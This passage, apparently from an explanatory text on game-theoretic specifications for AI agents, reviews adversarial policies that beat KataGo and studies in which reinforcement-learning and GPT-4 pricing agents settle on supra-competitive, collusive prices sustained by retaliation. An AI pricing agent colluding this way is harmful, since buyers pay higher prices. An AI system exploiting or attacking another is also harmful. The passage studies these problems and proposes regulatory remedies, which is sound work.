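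Defending against a known attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to its training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the ring attack's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. But the large-ring attacker, trained afterwards, won 75% of games at 4,096 visits after 293 GPU-days of additional training, compared with 1,098 for its predecessor. Changes to the training settings and luck may explain the difference, but the compute needed for an attack did not rise steadily.

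### Three replies on KataGo's behalf

KataGo never had an ε guarantee, so the attacks contradict no theorem. Idealised forms of self-play converge to equilibrium, but nobody had proved that KataGo's training came close to one. It would be unfair to fault its developers for missing that standard, but a designer who asked for an equilibrium still can't treat strong play as evidence of a small ε.

The attacker needed about a million games against a network that never changed, which is the case the ε-Nash condition covers. At 1,000 games a day, collecting that many would take almost three years. This could reassure a designer who runs every agent on private servers and limits access. It would not help the supplier of software for cars at a junction, because each owner has a copy and can run it as often as they like. Secrecy may also fail if an attack on a public program works on a similar private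 one, as it did for the human players.

The third reply, that developers can update a deployed program, is the most reassuring in practice. KataGo's updates stopped the attackers they targeted, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep adapting while an attacker is still learning. But every update creates a new joint policy with its own unknown ε. For example, the ban on early passing stopped the first attack but forced KataGo to make losing moves in positions where it should have passed, and another attacker learned to exploit this. A designer can rely on updates if somebody will notice an attack quickly and the losses before the repair are tolerable. A Go program would lose only a few games in that time, but cars at a junction could collide, so their designer would need a bound on ε before the first release.

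## Pricing algorithms and the choice among equilibria

Two sellers can both charge close to the monopoly price without either being able to gain by undercutting the other. Such a joint policy meets an ε-Nash specification with ε = 0, but buyers, who are not players, pay higher prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let reinforcement-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs usually settled on prices well above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

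### A market with two sellers

In each period, both sellers choose a price at the same time. A unit costs 1 to make, and the share of buyers who choose seller $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{4(2-p_i)}}{1 + e^{4(2-p_1)} + e^{4(2-p_2)}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator represents buyers who buy from neither seller. Seller $i$ earns $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. If the sellers competed only once, each would charge 1.47 in equilibrium, while a monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93.

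The table follows from this formula. Buyers' surplus is the average amount by which a buyer's valuation exceeds the price paid. The last column gives the extra profit per period from undercutting a rival that never reacts.

| Price charged by both | Profit per seller | Buyers' surplus | Gain from undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 1.58 | 0.266 | 0.613 | 0.004 |
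| 1.78 | 0.322 | 0.443 | 0.032 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 0.338 | 0.327 | 0.074 |

Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price earns the two sellers 0.23 more between them and costs buyers 0.39.

Each seller runs Q-learning with 15 possible prices. Its state $s$ is the pair of prices from the previous period, so it keeps 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After charging price $a$, earning profit $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it updates one of them:

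$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The discount factor γ is 0.95, so a profit one period later counts for 5% less. In period $t$ the program picks a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, and otherwise the price with the highest estimated value. Random choices are therefore frequent at first and eventually become very rare. A run ended once neither policy had changed for 100,000 periods. Runs lasted from about 400,000 periods to several million.

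### Prices, retaliation and best responses

Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome by the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers obtain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar r - r^N}{r^M - r^N},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average profit per seller at the end, $r^N$ the competitive profit and $r^M$ the monopoly profit. In their main experiment of 1,000 runs with α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, Δ averaged 85%. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

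To find out why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers forced one to lower its price for a single period, then let both programs follow their learned policies. Both sellers had been charging 1.78, and the other seller responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average, and over 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

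They also computed each seller's best response to the other's final policy. In 50.5% of runs, both sellers were playing a best response at the prices they had reached, and Δ in those runs was again about 85%. Over all runs, sellers lost an average of 0.2% of their payoff by not playing a best response. These policies are very close to equilibrium by the standards of the poker and Go programs. Calvano and colleagues conclude that even a smart opponent could gain little by exploiting these policies after learning has ended.

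### The folk theorem

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) studies the same market with only two prices, competitive and monopoly, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller earns 0.3375 if both charge the monopoly price and 0.2229 if both charge the competitive price. If only one seller charges the competitive price, that seller earns 0.3679.

Suppose both charge the high price until somebody undercuts, and the low price for ever after. Undercutting earns 0.3679 once and 0.2229 in every later period, so the high price holds if

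$$\frac{0.3375}{1-\gamma} \ge 0.3679 + \frac{0.2229\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{0.3679-0.3375}{0.3679-0.2229} \approx 0.21.$$

If the seller can undercut to any price, it does best at about 1.66, where it earns 0.412 for one period. The threshold is then 0.39. Real sellers are far more patient than this threshold requires. Den Boer and colleagues note that a γ of 0.9999 can be appropriate for prices that change daily when the annual interest rate is 3.7%.

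The *folk theorem* generalises the example. In an infinitely repeated game, sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others can force on it. In this market, every common price from 1.47 to 1.93 is an exact equilibrium outcome for some pair of policies at γ = 0.95. An ε below 0.02 excluded cooperation in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, but no choice of ε excludes the cartel in an endless game, because the cartel and competition both have an ε of zero.

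The specification therefore leaves the choice of equilibrium to the learning process, in which chance plays a large part. In 28% of the runs by Calvano and colleagues, both sellers ended at the same constant price, which ranged from 1.62 to 1.97. In 37%, the sellers settled on constant prices that differed from each other, and in the rest, prices cycled.

The learned policies also depend on the partner they were trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different runs, Δ initially fell from 85% to about 20%, before the programs had adapted to each other. As in six-player poker, policies taken from different equilibria need not form an equilibrium together.

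### Equilibrium or failure to learn

A seller may also keep its price high because it has never discovered that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this spurious collusion, and call collusion genuine only if retaliation sustains the high price. If ε is small enough, only genuine collusion passes an ε-Nash test.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, favour the second explanation. They simulated learning programs that trade a storable good, with battery operation as the application, and traced seemingly collusive behaviour to imperfect exploration. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, likewise argue that insufficient exploration can cause high prices. They also report that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones. Each such exploit is a profitable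 deviation, so ε was positive in those pairs.

The evidence from exploration is harder to interpret because heavy exploration also changes which policies are equilibria. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a finding that Q-learning does not collude if it explores enough. In the two-price market, however, den Boer and colleagues show that permanent retaliation stops being an equilibrium when sellers pick random prices more than 51.5% of the time. A more forgiving policy, which returns to the high price after both sellers have charged the low one, stops being an equilibrium above 29.2%. A seller whose rival prices this randomly has no reason to cooperate, however well it has learned, so competition under heavy exploration does not prove that high prices under light exploration are a mistake.

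Den Boer and colleagues also ran Q-learning 1,000 times in the two-price market. About 41% of runs ended with both sellers using the forgiving policy, 2.4% with permanent retaliation and 3.6% with permanent low prices. The remaining 53% did not end in an equilibrium, yet towards the end both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. Much of the high pricing therefore came from pairs of policies that were not equilibria.

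However, their definition requires a best response after every pair of prices, including pairs that never occur. If one seller retaliates permanently and the other uses the forgiving policy, both charge the high price and neither can gain by changing policy. These policies form an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but the pair counts towards the 53% because the forgiving seller would respond badly after a price war. The figure therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how many runs would fail an ε-Nash test.

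Their objection to the forced price cut is stronger. They construct two policies that normally charge the high price. If seller 1 undercuts, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, so the cut is unprofitable. But seller 1 never reacts when seller 2 undercuts, so seller 2 could earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375 by always charging the low price. The joint policy is therefore not an equilibrium, yet forcing a cut on seller 1 suggests that retaliation works. Forcing a cut on seller 2 would have shown that seller 1 does not retaliate.

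Calvano and colleagues' 2023 reply addresses a different critique, by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose programs reached high prices even though they had no memory of past prices and so could not retaliate. Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices to how those programs explore. The programs start with profit estimates that are far too high, try each price until it earns less than expected, and stop exploring when the estimates look realistic. Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. With random exploration, programs without memory almost always reached 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs with memory also priced competitively when they gave little weight to future profit, but earned over 80% of monopoly profit when they gave it a lot of weight.

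This pattern is good evidence for genuine collusion, since prices were high only where retaliation could work. The evidence is still indirect, because a program with memory has to learn many more estimates and so might miss a profitable deviation that a program without memory would find.

### The measurement that would settle the dispute

Computing the deviation gain would show which of the two explanations is right. Once learning has ended, the rival's policy is a fixed table with 225 entries, so a computer can find the best response exactly. This calculation covers every deviation, including long sequences of price cuts that the forced-cut test leaves out.

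At a common price of 1.78, a seller could gain 0.032 per period, or 10% of its profit, by permanently undercutting a rival that never reacted. The measured gain should therefore be near 10% if collusion is spurious in this sense, and zero if retaliation fully sustains the price.

The best-response calculation by Calvano and colleagues shows that, in half of the runs, the high prices are not a failure to optimise. Den Boer and colleagues object that a strategy equilibrium need not be collusive. But at prices this far above the competitive level, undercutting raises a firm's profit immediately, so it can be unprofitable overall only if the rival's later behaviour takes the gain away, whether or not that behaviour is called collusion.

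The main text of the 2020 article does not specify whether the average loss of 0.2% comes from one poor choice of price or from the same poor choice in every period. At γ = 0.95, the second loss can be twenty times the first. A single unpunished cut from 1.78 gains 0.032, which is 10% of the seller's one-period profit of 0.322 but only 0.5% of its discounted profit of 0.322/0.05 = 6.44. A loss of 0.2% is tiny compared with 10% but not with 0.5%. Publishing the full deviation gain for each run, alongside the gain from undercutting an unresponsive rival, would remove the ambiguity.

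Den Boer and colleagues would still object that this is the wrong game, because an owner chooses a learning program before the first sale. At γ = 0.95, the first 165 periods account for 99.9% of discounted profit, and by then the programs have learned almost nothing. In a test with γ = 0.9999, Den Boer and colleagues let one seller replace Q-learning with Exp3, a no-regret method. That seller's discounted profit from the start, measured on a scale like Δ, rose from 0.49 to 0.62, or about 5% more profit. The seller that kept Q-learning fell to 0.26.

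In the game of choosing programs, a pair of Q-learners therefore has an ε of at least 5% of profit. But throughout the test's roughly 84,500 periods, the Q-learner picks prices at random at least 71% of the time. Exp3 profits mostly from this random pricing, so the result doesn't show that anyone can exploit the finished policies.

The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both sellers must start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which suggests an explicit cartel agreement. It concludes that autonomous collusion has not yet proved a practical threat. In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick in which a different kind of learning program colluded genuinely and much faster. The time learning takes affects how likely a cartel is in practice, but a designer who trains policies in a simulator finishes that learning before deploying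 them.

### High prices without retaliation

Q-learning may not be the most relevant program, since the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) does clarify how Q-learning behaves. It gives conditions under which Q-learning sellers that stop experimenting stay at high prices, and a lower bound on the probability that this happens, for any number of sellers and any finite set of prices.

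Other recent work finds high prices with much simpler methods. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), each firm estimates demand as if it had no competitor and then charges the price that looks best. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes a version that begins with a period of random prices.

That can raise prices in the market above. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, of the 15 prices, 1.58 is the most profitable against a rival that prices at random. If both sellers learn this during the random period and then keep to that price, they charge 7% more than the competitive price without any threat of retaliation. Each could gain only 0.004 per period, or 1.5% of its profit, by undercutting the other, while buyers lose 0.10. This joint policy would meet the specification if ε were 2% of profit. Profit changes little near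 a seller's best price, so a small ε can permit a noticeable price increase even when sellers cannot retaliate.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that, contrary to a common view, programs can reach high prices without threats and still perform well. Suppose one seller always charges 1.64, and the other uses a program that quickly finds the most profitable price against it, about 1.55. The second seller cannot gain by changing. The first has little to gain if it is patient, because the second would soon follow any cut. The first earns about 0.237 and the second about 0.295, both more than the competitive 0.223. A ban on retaliation would not cover this pair, because neither program punishes the other.

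In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer published experiments in which GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar simulated market. The agents reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* also cites a result by Cao and Hu that sellers who share one AI model can end up with high prices because the common model correlates their choices. The exact gain from deviating would be hard to compute for language-model agents because their prices can depend on a long text record rather than 225 pairs of prices. A designer would have to rely on a search for deviations.

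### Remedies in the specification

Competitive and cartel pricing can both be exact equilibria, so a designer who cares about buyers has to specify more than ε. One option is a *welfare constraint*, which accepts only equilibria whose total payoff exceeds some level. The total must include the buyers' payoffs, because ranking candidates by the agents' welfare alone, as HighNashSearch does, would select the monopoly price in this market.

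Total surplus, including the buyers' share, is 1.16 at a price of 1.47, 1.15 at 1.58, 1.09 at 1.78 and 1.00 at 1.93. Requiring a total of at least 1.12 would exclude the usual outcome of Q-learning and keep the competitive equilibrium, so the constraint does not conflict with stability in this market. A similar constraint might conflict with stability at the junction, because the joint policy in which three cars succeeded was not an equilibrium.

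The constraint requires an estimate of what the products are worth to buyers, which cannot be inferred from sellers' profits. It also makes the computation harder, since finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even in two-player one-shot games. At the equilibrium it selects, the two owners could gain a combined 0.23 per period by returning to the monopoly price together, and the ε-Nash condition does not cover joint deviations. If the programs keep learning after release, someone has to keep checking that they satisfy the constraint.

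Counting buyers as players leaves every cartel equilibrium intact by itself. The demand formula already assumes that every buyer chooses the best available offer, so a buyer's deviation gain is zero at any price. Buyers' payoffs matter only if the designer also includes them in a welfare constraint. A large buyer could influence prices by threatening to refuse any price above 1.60, but it would lose purchases whenever it carried out the threat. The folk theorem would then apply to the larger game, which may again have many equilibria.

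The designer could instead forbid programs to react to a competitor's past prices. If neither seller can react, the competitive price is the only exact equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues found only modest extra profits for programs without memory. However, the restriction also prevents sellers from using information in their rivals' prices, such as signs that common costs have risen, and it is effective only if ε is small. In this market, an ε of 0.004 permits a price of 1.58, and an ε of 0.001 still permits about 1.53. Halving the increase over the competitive price requires reducing ε to roughly a quarter of its value, and a certificate from samples then needs about sixteen times as many simulator runs.

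A regulator could also act on the learning process. Abada and Lambin report that enforcing decentralised learning, or intervening at the right points during learning, can lead their trading programs to socially desirable outcomes. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities obtain pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market. The authorities would have to test competing programs together, because a program that sustains high prices with its usual rival may at first appear almost competitive with a new one.
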